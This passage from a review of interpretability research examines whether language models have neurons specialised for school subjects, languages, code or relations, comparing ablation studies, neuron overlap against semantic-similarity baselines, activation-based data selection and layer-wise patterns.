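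The classifier still identified the subject group from the models' activity with over 85% accuracy. Always choosing elementary science, the largest group, would have been right a little over 40% of the time. Elementary science is also the only group whose questions don't come from MMLU, so the classifier may have recognised the style of a question collection as well as the subject of the questions.

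### Code neurons and mathematics

Armstrong and colleagues also silenced the language and code neurons while the models solved 150 problems from GSM8K, a collection of school math word problems in English. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with silencing random neurons.

| Neurons silenced | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-3B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | −17.3 | −24.0 | −16.0 |
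| English | +1.3 | −13.3 | −2.0 |
| Spanish | −4.0 | 0.0 | −3.3 |
| Chinese | −1.3 | −10.0 | +0.7 |

Silencing code neurons causes a loss of more than three standard errors in every model, although the problems contain no code. Han and colleagues, who chose neurons by attribution score, also found that arithmetic and code share many neurons. The overlap may arise because both depend on the same step-by-step reasoning. Or it may arise because both contain many digits, brackets and equals signs, which are much rarer in the encyclopedia articles and translated sentences that represented the other domains. If these symbols are the reason, code neurons should matter less for problems and solutions that spell out all numbers and operations in words.

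Armstrong and colleagues conclude that mathematical reasoning relies on code neurons rather than English ones. That fits Qwen and Mistral, but in Llama the English neurons mattered too. The team attributes the varying effect of the Chinese neurons to how much Chinese mathematics they presume each model's training data contained. If that were right, Qwen, which comes from a Chinese company, should probably have lost more points than Llama, but it lost far fewer. With only 150 problems, Llama's 10-point loss is about two standard errors, so the variation may be largely due to chance.

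### Whether separate tokens produce separate neurons

Armstrong and colleagues propose that groups of specialised neurons form if and only if the training data consists of separate kinds of tokens. Training changes a model's weights slightly after each batch of text. Chinese text mostly changes neurons that respond to Chinese characters and largely doesn't affect those used for English. Over billions of tokens, this would produce a population of neurons devoted to Chinese. A text on cellular respiration and one on differential equations share most of their everyday words and all of their grammar, so both would change the same neurons.

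The team examined only finished models, so it has not tested this account of training. Languages also differ in grammar as well as tokens. Serbian would be a better comparison, because people write it in both the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets, with the same grammar and meaning but hardly any shared tokens. If separate tokens are enough to produce separate neurons, a model trained on plenty of text in both alphabets should have separate neurons for each.

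The "only where" half of the claim is harder to defend, because Han and colleagues' physical and social tasks all use everyday English, yet silencing the neurons for physical tasks still hurt performance on other physical tasks about four times as much as on tasks from other domains.

### Neurons for one kind of fact

In *On Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) found damage within English that was selective for categories much narrower than school subjects. They studied 12 relations, such as the one between a company and its chief executive or between a star and its constellation, in the 7B and 13B versions of Llama 2.

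For each relation, the team gave the model short prompts such as "The CEO of NVIDIA is? Answer:" along with four times as many prompts about other relations. They averaged each neuron's output over the tokens of a prompt and asked how well this one number identified the relation. Their measure, average precision, is 1 if every prompt about the relation produces a higher output than every other prompt. They silenced the 3,000 neurons with the highest scores, or 0.36% of the total in the smaller model, and tested the model on 50 facts about people, companies or places that had not appeared in the selection prompts. (Their definition of a neuron covers the outputs of all three feed-forward matrices, so it includes more than the entries of h.)

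This rule finds consistent differences, even small ones. A neuron with an output of 1.1 on every prompt about chief executives and 1.0 on every other prompt would get a perfect score, but it would fall far short of the 60% share that Armstrong and colleagues require. Short prompts also make differences easier to find, because the words that express the relation make up a good part of the average.

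Silencing the chosen neurons lowered accuracy for most relations, while silencing 3,000 random neurons made little difference. For constellations, silencing 50 neurons lowered accuracy from 80% to 50%. For people's occupations, the model still answered about 20% of questions correctly after 50,000 neurons were silenced. Average accuracy on the other relations stayed fairly stable until the team had silenced between 3,000 and 10,000 neurons.

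Some relations did affect others. Silencing the neurons for the sport a person plays greatly reduced accuracy on the person's position, but not the other way round, presumably because the model has to work out the sport first. The sets for mothers and fathers share 2,053 of their 3,000 neurons, where about 11 would be expected by chance, but the prompts for these two relations also mention many of the same people. Silencing one relation's neurons sometimes improved accuracy on another, which Liu and colleagues call interference. With 50 test facts, the standard error can be as high as 7 percentage points, so the smaller improvements may be noise.

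For many facts, the model seems to have two groups of neurons, either of which is enough to recall the fact. Liu and colleagues looked at 103 questions that the 7B model could answer after they silenced the top 1,000 neurons for a relation, but not after they silenced the top 3,000. When they silenced only the 2,000 additional neurons, the model failed on 25 of the questions. It failed on the other 78 only when both groups were silenced. The same could happen with school subjects, so a set of neurons may contribute even if silencing it alone does little damage.

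Silencing these neurons, which were chosen with English prompts, usually lowered accuracy in German, Spanish, French, Chinese and Japanese too. The models therefore used some of the same neurons for English and Chinese questions that share almost no tokens, even though they used partly different neurons for English questions that look much alike. We would not expect this from the token explanation, though a weaker version of it could perhaps still hold, since each relation has a few characteristic words of its own.

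### Losing the topic but keeping the pattern

*Archetypal contexts in the neurons of language models*, by David Nordfors, tries to separate the topic of a text from the pattern of relations it describes. One of its texts explains how an ecosystem can suddenly collapse under stress. The topic is ecology and the pattern is a tipping point, which could also occur in politics or cell biology. Nordfors asked Qwen3.8-27B to name both, silenced one set of neurons on every token, and asked again.

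Silencing the tipping-point neurons made the model describe the pattern as the Dunning–Kruger effect (the tendency of people with little skill to overrate themselves). It still recognised ecology, though it called the text ecological nonsense. Silencing the ecology neurons made it assign the text to biophysics, though it still recognised a critical threshold. Silencing at least as many random neurons changed neither answer. Neuropsychologists call this pair of opposite losses a double dissociation. It is stronger evidence than a single loss, which could occur because one question is harder and any damage would affect its answer first.

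The demonstration has serious limits. Each set contains 40,000 to 53,000 neurons, about 4% of the model, and Nordfors does not disclose the method that produced the sets. The paper shows 14 texts, all written for the test and selected afterwards because their results were clear. Silencing a pattern's neurons removed the pattern in most of the texts tried, but left the topic intact less often. Nordfors attributes this to the crude silencing method, which removes every neuron that contributes heavily to a pattern, even if it also contributes to a topic.

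The reverse test, silencing a topic's neurons, appears for only two texts. The second text compares a deadlocked parliament to a jammed pile of grains. With its politics neurons silenced, the model misidentified the text as being about glass, because the metaphor had introduced another topic.

Some of the losses are also debatable. For a text about a dominant preprint server, the intact model named network effects and described a self-reinforcing cycle. After silencing, it named a self-feeding loop, a phrase from the text, and the automatic scoring counted the pattern as lost.

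Naming a subject is also a much narrower ability than answering questions about it, which Armstrong and colleagues tested. A model could lose the ability to produce the word "ecology" and still correctly answer a question about what too much phosphorus does to a lake. Nordfors has released the neuron sets and the code, so other researchers could test the silenced model on ecology questions.

### Making a subject's neurons stronger

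If a model has neurons that help with one subject, amplifying them might improve its answers. Pan and colleagues tested this in Qwen2.5-3B, using their lists of the 500 most active neurons in each layer for each of 14 exam subjects. They multiplied the activations of the top 100 by 1.5 and those of the next 400 by 1.2. On a small set of validation questions, amplifying these neurons in one layer at a time helped for 21 of the 36 layers. Amplifying them in all 21 of those layers together raised accuracy on new questions from 31.56% to 32.92%. Amplifying them in all 36 layers lowered it to 29.41%.

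The results varied by subject, and they differed when the team repeated the test on Qwen3-8B. The table gives accuracy before amplification and the change in percentage points.

| Subject | Qwen2.5-3B, before | Change | Qwen3-8B, before | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 12.78% | +5.29 | 25.11% | −0.44 |
| Engineering | 28.21% | +5.13 | 43.59% | +3.59 |
| Physics | 19.54% | +3.07 | 41.38% | −0.77 |
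| Mathematics | 20.66% | +0.74 | 36.53% | +2.58 |
| Biology | 59.31% | −1.38 | 70.34% | −1.38 |
| Philosophy | 33.66% | −4.95 | 38.61% | 0.00 |
| All 14 subjects | 31.56% | +1.36 | 44.20% | +0.45 |

The largest changes involve only a few questions. Judging by the percentages, the smaller model went from 29 to 41 correct answers out of 227 in chemistry and from 34 to 29 out of 101 in philosophy. Most of the questions have ten options, so its initial chemistry score was little better than guessing. Only engineering gained more than three points in both models.

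More importantly, Pan and colleagues don't report what happens when they amplify one subject's neurons on another subject's questions. The lists of neurons for different subjects overlap a good deal, so the gain in chemistry could come from neurons that help with any calculation or with choosing an option, and amplifying law neurons might have raised the chemistry score just as much.

The team's full method uses a small trained network to set the strength of each neuron for each question. It improved all seven models they tested by between 1.07 and 6.94 points on the same benchmark. The network learned from the correct answers to thousands of similar questions. Ordinary further training improved Qwen3-8B by 4.13 points, almost as much as the full method's 4.33, so the improvement is weak evidence that the model has neurons for particular subjects.

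### Why Armstrong and Han reach different conclusions

Armstrong and colleagues conclude that models have no separable neurons for school subjects, while Han and colleagues conclude that models have largely separate neurons for four kinds of thinking. The two experiments differ in almost every choice that could affect the result.

| | Armstrong and colleagues | Han and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rule | Share of activity, averaged over all tokens | Attribution score from minimal pairs, at the last token |
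| Domains | Four groups of school subjects | Language, formal, physical and social tasks |
| Model size | 1.5 to 7 billion parameters | 24 to 123 billion parameters |
| Neurons silenced | 2% | 0.1% |
| Replacement value | Zero | Value from the altered prompt |
| Accuracy loss, same domain | 12 to 18 points | 25.9 points |
| Accuracy loss, other domains | 3 to 8 points | 2.5 points |

The fraction of neurons silenced could account for much of the gap. When Han and colleagues raised it from 1% to 5%, the ratio of same-domain to other-domain damage fell from 4.7 to 2.6. At the 2% that Armstrong and colleagues silenced, the same ratio would presumably be between three and four. Armstrong and colleagues' subject figures imply ratios from 2.4 or less in one model to 3.9 or more in another, so at equal fractions, school subjects and kinds of thinking might look about equally separable. But the fraction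 can't explain everything, because languages and code stayed almost perfectly separate at 2%. Armstrong and colleagues also report that damage to subjects was indistinguishable from random damage at every fraction from 0.5% to 20%, which is hard to reconcile with their own matrix.

The replacement value matters less, since the damage that Han and colleagues measured was smaller but still selective when they used zeros.

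No one has run either experiment on models of the size used in the other. Small models may lack separate neurons for different subjects because they aren't good enough at those subjects, much as GPT-2 lacked the separation between kinds of reasoning. The models Armstrong and colleagues used are small enough that this could matter.

Onami, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Level Analysis of Large Language Model in Legal Domain Reasoning*, come closest to filling the gap. They studied seven models of roughly 4 to 20 billion parameters and chose neurons for each of seven tasks: three law exams, mathematics, medicine, physical common sense and translation. They scored each neuron by multiplying its activation by the gradient of the correct answer's probability. When they set the top 0.5% for a task to zero, accuracy on that task usually fell to almost nothing. In three models, accuracy on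 the other tasks mostly held up, but in Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B it collapsed on nearly all of them. When they left the neurons that appeared in all seven sets unchanged, the damage was limited to the chosen task in every model.

These scores are too erratic to be reliable evidence for subject neurons. In Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy on medical exam questions fell from 67% to 0.02%, far below what guessing would give, so the model had probably stopped producing readable answers. Gemma-4-E4B scored 0.76% on a two-option test before any neurons were silenced. In Qwen3-8B, silencing random neurons raised the score on a Swiss law exam from 14% to 44%. The seven tasks also differ in language and format, so neurons for Chinese exam questions could be mistaken for neurons for Chinese law.

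The selection rule remains a strong suspect, since the two rules look for different things. But gradients may not be essential. *RACE* introduces a rule that uses only a model's activity and compares it with gradient-based rules in the same models. At each token examined, it measures how much a neuron adds in the direction of its block's total output y:

contribution of neuron i = hᵢ (wᵢ · y) / |y|

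The contributions of all the neurons in a block add up to |y|, the length of its output. The rule scores each neuron by its average contribution minus a margin for uncertainty, so neurons whose contribution is high and varies little score best. According to *RACE*, silencing neurons chosen this way damaged the target domain more selectively than silencing neurons chosen by gradients, and the scoring took about a hundredth of the computation. But *RACE* tested only code and mathematics, and its gradient rules did not use minimal pairs, so it remains unclear what either rule would find for biology and law.

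To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to test both selection rules on both kinds of domain in the same models. Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-32B would be natural choices because they belong to the same family and each team has already used one of them. The fraction of neurons removed and the replacement value would have to stay the same throughout. The measure should be the probability of the correct answer, which can keep falling after accuracy has reached guessing level.

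A collection of minimal pairs for school subjects is still missing. One biology pair could be "Which part of a cell builds proteins?" and "Which part of a cell releases energy from sugar?" Researchers would choose neurons using one subject, such as anatomy, and then measure the damage to performance on genetics and contract law. If attribution scores identified neurons that matter for genetics but not for contract law, and activity shares missed them, the finding of Armstrong and colleagues would be a product of their selection rule. If both rules instead failed on school subjects but succeeded on physical and social reasoning, both teams would be right, and models would divide their neurons by the kind of thinking a text requires rather than by its topic. A difference that appeared only in the 32B model would suggest that model size is the cause.

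## Neuron overlap compared with semantic similarity

Two texts about buoyancy will probably share words such as "water", "heavy" and "sinks". If a model uses many of the same neurons for both, the neurons may simply be responding to those words or their meanings, and the overlap would be weak evidence about how the model reasons. This explanation could apply to almost every result about neuron sets, because texts from one domain are nearly always more alike than texts from different domains. To test it, researchers measure the similarity of the texts without using neurons, then check whether neuron overlap follows the domains more closely than that similarity does.

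### Four measures of similarity

All four measures turn a text into a vector and compare vectors by cosine similarity.

TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency) counts words and gives more weight to rare ones. In its standard form,

weight of a word in a text = count × log(number of texts / number of texts containing the word)

With 46 texts, each occurrence of a word adds 3.8 to its TF-IDF weight if no other text contains the word, 0.7 if half of the texts do, and nothing if they all do. TF-IDF treats "boat" and "ship" as no more closely related than "boat" and "tax".

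Averaged word vectors correct this. GloVe, a method from 2014, gives each word a vector that depends on which words tend to occur near it, so "boat" and "ship" get similar vectors. The vector for a text is the average of its words' vectors. This average ignores word order, so "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" get the same vector.

A separate model computes a sentence embedding from the whole text. SBERT, a common choice, was trained on human judgments of which sentences have similar meanings, and it can account for both synonyms and word order.

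The last measure averages a language model's own input embeddings, the vectors it looks up for each token before the first layer. These vectors are the model's starting representation of the text, but they don't reflect context, so "bank" has the same vector in a sentence about rivers as in one about loans.

### Four texts on which the measures disagree

Suppose a researcher compares four questions:

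- Boat sum: "Six boats left the harbour and two came back. How many are still at sea?"
- Boat physics: "A boat has a large hole below the waterline. Will it float?"
- Bread sum: "Nora baked nine loaves and sold four. How many are left?"
- Bread physics: "A loaf stays in a very hot oven all night. Will it burn?"

The figures in this table are invented.

| Pair | In common | Embedding similarity | Overlap fraction |
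|---|---|---|---|
| Boat sum, boat physics | Topic | 0.6 | 5% |
| Bread sum, bread physics | Topic | 0.6 | 5% |
| Boat sum, bread sum | Task | 0.3 | 25% |
| Boat physics, bread physics | Task | 0.3 | 25% |
| Boat sum, bread physics | Neither | 0.1 | 5% |
| Boat physics, bread sum | Neither | 0.1 | 5% |

The simplest comparison is to correlate the last two columns. Many papers call this representational similarity analysis. The correlation here is −0.11, so the embedding similarity of two questions barely predicts how many neurons they share.

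The researcher could also use a clustering algorithm to split the questions into two groups, once for each column. Clustering by neuron overlap puts the sums in one group and the physics questions in the other, so the adjusted Rand index against the tasks is 1. Clustering by embeddings separates the questions about boats from those about bread, and the index is −0.5.

A regression uses both columns at once:

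neuron overlap = a + b × (1 if the task is the same, otherwise 0) + c × embedding similarity

Here b is 20 percentage points and c is zero, so the overlap rises when two questions share a task but not when they share a topic. The regression can separate these effects because topic and task vary independently in the four questions. If all the sums were about boats and all the physics questions about bread, every pair that shared a task would also share a topic, and no regression could separate the two effects.

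### Similar wording in the 46 tasks

Han and colleagues grouped their 46 tasks by shared neurons, and the groups largely matched the four domains. As a control, they repeated the grouping with each of the four text measures, representing each task by the average vector of its original prompts (for TF-IDF, by one vector for all the prompts together). They also ran the regression on all 1,035 pairs of tasks, using one text measure at a time and replacing "same task" with "same domain".

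| Measure | Agreement with the four domains (adjusted Rand index) | Domain effect on neuron overlap after controlling for this measure |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron overlap | 0.78 | – |
| SBERT | 0.39 | 0.14 |
| GloVe | 0.36 | 0.47 |
| TF-IDF | 0.12 | 0.38 |
| Input embeddings of Qwen2.5-32B | 0.04 | 0.42 |

No text measure recovered the domains nearly as well as neuron overlap. Word counts fail because tasks in the same domain can have no words in common. For example, "132 − 129 =" and "one hundred and sixteen plus six hundred and ninety-five equals" both require arithmetic.

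The last column gives each effect in standard deviations of neuron overlap. With SBERT as the control, two tasks from the same domain overlap by 0.14 standard deviations more than two equally similar tasks from different domains. All four effects are significant (p < 0.001). Han and colleagues conclude that the neurons reflect the computations of each domain and not just the meaning of the prompts.

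The SBERT result supports this less strongly than the p-value suggests. Han and colleagues don't report the domain effect without a control, but their effect sizes for individual models imply it would be at least 0.65. Controlling for SBERT similarity therefore removes more than three-quarters of the effect.

The estimate of 0.14 for the domain may be too low, because tasks that need the same reasoning usually have similar prompts, and the estimate includes only the overlap that SBERT can't predict. It may also be too high, because SBERT measures meaning imperfectly, and any similarity it misses can show up as an effect of the domain. The regression therefore doesn't show that three-quarters of the overlap comes from meaning alone.

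A stronger embedding model might reduce the effect further. The SBERT model in this study produces vectors of only 384 numbers, and it was the only one of the four measures to process whole sentences. Han and colleagues also didn't combine the measures in one regression, although GloVe and TF-IDF might capture similarities that SBERT misses.

Comparing neuron overlap with the same model's hidden states would be a harder test than comparing it with the input embeddings. Several layers into Qwen2.5-32B, a hidden state may already represent that a question is about floating and sinking, even if the model has not yet computed the answer. Researchers could group the 46 tasks by their hidden states at every layer. If the grouping from an early layer recovered the domains as well as neuron overlap does, the overlap would be poor evidence of separate reasoning.

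The comparison is also mismatched because the neuron scores come from the difference between two prompts with different answers, whereas the text measures use only the first prompt of each pair. For example, some physical and logic tasks both change their prompts by reversing the question, but those prompts have little else in common. Subtracting one prompt's embedding from the other's would measure the change in the text itself, which is closer to what the neuron scores capture.

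### GPT-2 as a control

Han and colleagues also ran their analysis on GPT-2 Small, a model with 124 million parameters. GPT-2 represents the meanings of words such as "grateful" and "float" to some extent, but it can't solve most of the reasoning tasks. If similar meanings were enough to produce the four groups of neurons, GPT-2 should have these groups too.

A pair of prompts counted as solved only if the model preferred the right answer for both, which guessing would achieve 25% of the time. GPT-2 solved 77% of the language pairs but only 3% of the formal, 5% of the physical and 9% of the social ones. The last three scores are below 25% because the model mostly preferred the same answer for both prompts, which guarantees one mistake.

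In GPT-2, the Jaccard index within domains was 2.7 times the index across domains, compared with 3.5 to 5.9 times in the large models. Without the language tasks, the ratio fell to 1.6 and was borderline significant (p = 0.05). Leaving out any other domain didn't lower the ratio. GPT-2 therefore separates language from the three kinds of reasoning, but hardly separates those three from one another.

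This fits the view that the separation depends on being able to do the tasks, but other explanations are possible. If switching prompts barely affects GPT-2, its attribution scores may be mostly noise, and noisy sets overlap little however the model is organised. The sets are also tiny. The top 0.1% of GPT-2 Small's 36,864 neurons is 37 neurons, so a single shared neuron gives a Jaccard index of 1.4%. A model this small probably also represents meaning less well, so it isn't a clean example of a model that represents meaning but lacks the reasoning.

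A closer comparison would use the pairs that the large models got wrong, which Han and colleagues left out. Repeating the analysis on these pairs would keep the model, topics and format the same and change only whether the model succeeded. If the neuron sets still grouped by domain just as clearly, that would suggest that meaning or format causes the grouping.

### The same meaning in different forms

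Another approach is to change a text's wording but keep its meaning. *An examination of the effect of model size on interpretability* (2026), a post on LessWrong, did this with 688 short texts in 241 sets. One set consists of "8-3", "Eight minus three" and "Three less than eight". Others contain a remark with and without emojis, a line of Python code and its description in English, or a greeting in Spanish, French and German. The post measured sparse autoencoder features of the hidden states in GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 9B, not neurons, so its results apply to neurons only indirectly.

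The post selected the five features most specific to each combination of topic and form, such as simple sums in digits. These "specialists" were strongly active on many texts with that combination and on few texts about other topics. The lists of specialists for two forms of the same topic had an average Jaccard index of 0.151 in GPT-2 and 0.181 in Gemma. About a third of the 19 pairs of forms shared no specialists. The post concludes that specialists detect the form of a text and not its meaning.

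The post's conclusion is stronger than its results support. A Jaccard index of 0.151 means that two lists of five share between one and two features on average, whereas two random lists from the 24,576 features for GPT-2 would almost never share any. Some specialists must therefore respond to a topic in more than one form. The post also doesn't compare the same form across topics, such as sums written in words with code described in words, so its specialists could be specific to a combination of topic and form.

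Comparing all the features at once gave a different pattern. In GPT-2, the cosine similarity was 0.50 for texts on the same topic in different forms and 0.14 for texts on different topics. In Gemma, the figures were 0.83 and 0.70. (Elsewhere the post gives 0.93 and 0.80 for Gemma, but the gap is the same.) Both Gemma figures are high because each text activated between 7% and 38% of Gemma's features, compared with about 1% of GPT-2's, so any two texts shared many active features.

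Specialist features can reflect a text's form while the whole vector reflects its topic, because five features make up very little of the vector. A feature for digits would separate "8-3" from "Eight minus three", even if dozens of less specific features responded to both. A study that examines only the most selective units could therefore miss most of what two texts on the same topic have in common. The selection rules discussed earlier carry the same risk because they keep only a small share of a model's neurons.

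It's less certain that the whole vectors reflect meaning. Shared vocabulary could explain part of the similarity, and the post includes no word-count baseline to test this. For example, "Sine squared theta plus cosine squared theta equals one" and its longer version, which begins "The square of the sine of theta", use nearly the same words. Three of the post's seven topics are styles: formal, conversational and social media. A reference to a statute and a statement about laboratory results both count as "formal", despite their different subjects.

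The post tested four layers in each model. In GPT-2, texts grouped by topic in all four (layers 6, 8, 10 and 11 of 12). In Gemma, they did so at layer 41 of 42 but not at layers 23, 30 or 37. Doimo and colleagues found almost the reverse for exam subjects, which formed the clearest clusters near the input. But the post has no data from the first half of either model, so it can't show where the grouping begins.

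Finally, the post reports that setting specialists to zero while the models completed sentences and solved problems had little or no effect on the output in most combinations of topic, form and layer. Languages were the main exception. Removing the Spanish specialists at layer 37 of Gemma changed about 91% of its answers to Spanish prompts, while removing the specialists for formal English changed almost none at any layer. Armstrong and colleagues found a similar contrast between languages and school subjects when they silenced neurons.

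### Choosing training data by activity

If a model's activity captures something about a text that sentence embeddings miss, it should be useful for choosing training data. A developer with a few examples of a target task can select the most similar instructions from a large general collection, train the model on those instructions and their answers, and test it on the task. Different measures of similarity lead to different selections, and the developer can compare test scores to see which selection improved the model more.

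Ma, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Task-Specific Data Selection for Instruction Tuning via Monosemantic Neuronal Activations*, used sparse autoencoder features. They took the hidden states from the second-to-last layer of Llama-3-8B, kept the 192 strongest features for each token and averaged them over the text. They compared each text with the average of the target examples using a version of the Jaccard index that works for activations of any size:

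similarity = sum of the smaller values / sum of the larger values

If a text has activations of 2 and 0 on two features and the target has 1 and 1, the similarity is (1 + 0)/(2 + 1), or 0.33.

The team selected 5% of each of two collections, OpenHermes-2.5 and LESS, and trained Llama-3.1-8B on the selected data. The table gives average scores over five tests for OpenHermes-2.5 and over three for LESS. BM25 is a search formula that matches words much as TF-IDF does, and BGE is a sentence embedding model.

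| Basis for selection | OpenHermes-2.5 | LESS |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder features | 55.75 | 67.20 |
| Neuron activations | not reported | 65.95 |
| BM25 | 54.46 | 65.41 |
| BGE | 54.66 | 65.39 |
| Hidden states | 54.26 | 65.19 |
| Random choice | 52.69 | 66.08 |
| No further training | 51.68 | 66.55 |

The features scored highest on both collections, and also when the team trained OLMo-7B and Llama-2-13B. The neurons scored much lower, about half a point above BGE but slightly below random choice and below the model with no further training. Ma and colleagues blame polysemantic neurons, which can make unrelated texts look similar. The similarity formula may also matter, because the team compared hidden states by cosine similarity, which worked less well for the features than the Jaccard formula did.

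A smaller experiment in the same paper is more relevant to topic. It tested whether each method retrieved the piece of knowledge needed for each of 122 physics questions. The features succeeded for 81.15% of the questions and BGE for 78.69%, a difference of only three questions.

Similar activity can also reflect similar text length. When Ma and colleagues summed the activations over a text instead of averaging them, the method tended to select texts about as long as the target examples. For MMLU, the selected texts averaged 153 tokens and the examples 151. With averaging, the selected texts were more than three times as long as the examples, and the model scored 64.5 instead of 62.9. Neuron comparisons that sum over tokens could have the same problem if texts in one domain are consistently longer than in another.

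*Neuron-Aware Data Selection in Instruction Tuning for Large Language Models* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger advantage for selecting data by neuron activity rather than by embeddings. Its method, NAIT, records how activations change between the first and last tokens of the target examples and finds the main direction of that change in each layer. It then scores each candidate text by how far its activations lie in those directions. The team trained Llama-2-7B on the top-scoring 10% of 52,000 texts. Across three target tasks, the average score on five tests was 41.2 to 41.3, compared with 38.4 to 39.5 for selection by embeddings.

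However, those were averaged input embeddings, the measure that did worst in Han and colleagues' comparison. In the NAIT paper, a random 10% of the texts gives an average of 39.7 on these five tests, higher than the embeddings achieved with any of the three targets. So NAIT beat a weak competitor, and the paper doesn't test it against a sentence embedding model such as SBERT or BGE.

NAIT also may not select by topic. About 59% of the selected texts were the same for different target tasks, and texts chosen for mathematics gave the best average over all the tests. Both results would be expected if the method mainly finds texts that are useful for training in general.

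In *Support or Magnitude?*, Le (October 2026) tested six methods, including NAIT, on three models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters. Each method selected 30,000 texts from a pool of about 100,000, and Le ranked the methods on five benchmarks by their best score from three rounds of training. Random choice had an average rank of 2.73, NAIT 3.40 and a method based on how often neurons are active 3.60. Only one method beat random choice, with an average rank of 2.27. It favours texts whose contributions to the prediction are spread over many units, and it uses no examples of the target task, so its success can't come from similarity to that task.

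Le also measured how close the selected texts were to each benchmark, using a newer embedding model, BGE-M3. The rank correlation between closeness and score was 0.53 on the mathematics benchmark and weak on the other four. The mathematics result is based on 15 data points (p is about 0.04), and Le didn't correct for testing five benchmarks.

Training scores are a poor way to decide between neuron overlap and semantic similarity. Similar texts aren't necessarily the most useful to train on, however similarity is measured, and choosing texts at random often works about as well.

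### Sending questions to different models

The routing experiment by Hipolito Garcia and colleagues has a similar problem. They used three versions of Phi-3-mini: one with further training in mathematics, one with further training in medicine, and the original for law and the humanities. A small network, trained on the hidden states of 4,000 labelled questions, chose which version should answer each new question. They tested this network against a semantic router, which chose by comparing the question's sentence embedding with 1,000 sample questions from each domain.

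Routing by hidden states averaged 39.5% accuracy over six tests. The semantic router's scores average 34.7%, although the paper reports their average as 33.6%. Sending every question in a test to the version meant for that subject gave 35.2%.

Almost all of the advantage of routing by hidden states comes from two mathematics tests. On the word problems in GSM8K, it scored 56.0%, compared with 37.4% for the semantic router. On MATH, a harder collection, the scores were 14.4% and 6.4%. The two methods were nearly equal on the other four tests, averaging 41.7% and 41.0%.

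Better subject recognition can't explain the GSM8K result. A router that identified every question as mathematics would send them all to the mathematics version, which scored only 40.0%. To reach 56.0%, the network must have sent many questions to one of the other versions, which evidently solved them more often, although the paper's own labels would count those choices as mistakes. The hidden states may contain useful information about which version will succeed, but the experiment doesn't show that they identify topics better than sentence embeddings do. Showing that would require reporting how often each method chose the right domain.

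### Similarity in a model's own answers

Sentence embeddings come from a different model, and their similarities may not match those of the model being studied. *From Associations to Activations* (Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues, 2026) instead compared the hidden states of eight models with similarities derived from the models' own answers. It used 5,000 common nouns and two tasks from psychology. In the forced-choice task, a model received a word and 16 candidates, and picked the two most closely related to it. In the free-association task, it received only the word and gave five associations.

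The team ran more than 17.5 million trials and treated two words as similar if they led to similar answers. For 500,000 pairs of words, they correlated these similarities with the cosine similarities of the hidden states in each layer. They first subtracted the average vector from every hidden state so that a component shared by all the words wouldn't dominate the cosine similarities. Han and colleagues don't mention doing this for input embeddings, and its absence might partly explain why that measure did so badly.

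Forced choices matched the hidden states much better than free associations did. Schiekiera and colleagues attribute this to how much the answers overlap. In the forced-choice task, every word appears once as a candidate for every other word, so any two words have comparable results. In free association, a model can answer with any word, and most pairs of words have few answers in common.

The forced choices also helped predict the hidden-state similarity of words the team had held back, even after the team accounted for FastText word vectors (which resemble GloVe), vectors from the older model BERT, and the average similarities in the other seven models. Each model therefore has some similarities of its own that general measures of meaning don't capture.

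Part of the 0.14 that remained after Han and colleagues controlled for SBERT could therefore be similarity in meaning that exists for Qwen or Llama but not for SBERT. The forced-choice task could provide a better control. Researchers would show Qwen2.5-32B one prompt from the 46 tasks with several others, ask which of the others are closest to it in meaning, and repeat this until they had a similarity for every pair of tasks. They could then check whether, among pairs the model treats as equally similar, tasks from the same domain still share more neurons than tasks from different domains.

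## How specialisation changes from the first layer to the last

Most of the results so far combine all of a model's neurons or come from a single layer. Studies that compare layers have produced different results about where topics matter most. Doimo and colleagues found the clearest subject clusters in the first sixth of the network, but lists of active neurons seem to differ most by subject about two-thirds of the way through.

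### Surface patterns first, meanings later

Most later work builds on the account by Geva and colleagues, who studied a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia articles. They picked ten neurons at random from each layer, ran the model on every prefix of every training sentence ("I", "I love", "I love dogs"), and collected the 25 prefixes that activated each neuron most. Graduate students then looked for patterns that occurred in at least three of the 25. They labelled each pattern as shallow, such as a repeated word, or semantic, such as a repeated topic.

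Shallow patterns dominated layers 1 to 9, and semantic patterns dominated layers 10 to 16. One neuron in layer 1 responded to texts ending in "substitutes", whatever their topic. A neuron in layer 6 responded to military texts ending in "base" or "bases". One in layer 16 responded to texts about television shows, even though the texts had no obvious wording in common.

In a further test that didn't rely on human judgement, the team took 100 neurons per layer and removed one token from each of the 50 texts that activated them most. Removing the last token changed the activations less in upper layers than in lower ones, so the upper neurons depended less on that token.

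The labels are less certain. Only one student labelled each neuron, so it's unknown how often two students would have agreed. "Semantic" also covers more than topics, including texts that end partway through a time range, such as "between 3 pm and 7".

The upper neurons were also more closely tied to the model's output. For each neuron, Geva and colleagues compared the token it promoted most with the token that followed its strongest trigger. The two almost never matched in layers 1 to 10. From layer 11, the match rate rose quickly to 3.5%, compared with 0.0004% for random guesses.

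Researchers still use this description of the feed-forward block. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), for example, treats each neuron as a pattern detector with a fixed output. Recent evidence gives less support to the simple progression from surface to meaning. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) used classifiers to identify the input token from its hidden state. Their accuracy was highest in the earliest layers, fell in the middle, partly recovered, then fell again near the output, so information about the exact word doesn't just fade as the model processes meaning.

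Many researchers now describe three stages instead of two. Chen and colleagues, for instance, suppose that early layers extract simple features, middle layers build up subject knowledge and the top layers mainly predict the next token.

### Where the subject neurons are

Pan and colleagues compared their lists of the 500 most active neurons in four of the 36 layers of Qwen2.5-3B. In layer 5, the lists for nearly every pair of school subjects overlapped heavily. In layer 15, similar subjects still shared many neurons, but dissimilar ones shared far fewer. This contrast was strongest in layer 25. In layer 35, the overlap rose again for subjects in general, and groups of related subjects became harder to see. Because the comparison covered only four layers, the contrast could peak well before or after layer 25.

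Chen and colleagues selected neurons by their contribution to the answer and found most of them in layers 15 to 18 and around layer 30 of Llama-2-7B's 32 layers. The group around layer 30 would probably have been larger if they hadn't removed "common neurons", which tend to be in the top layer.

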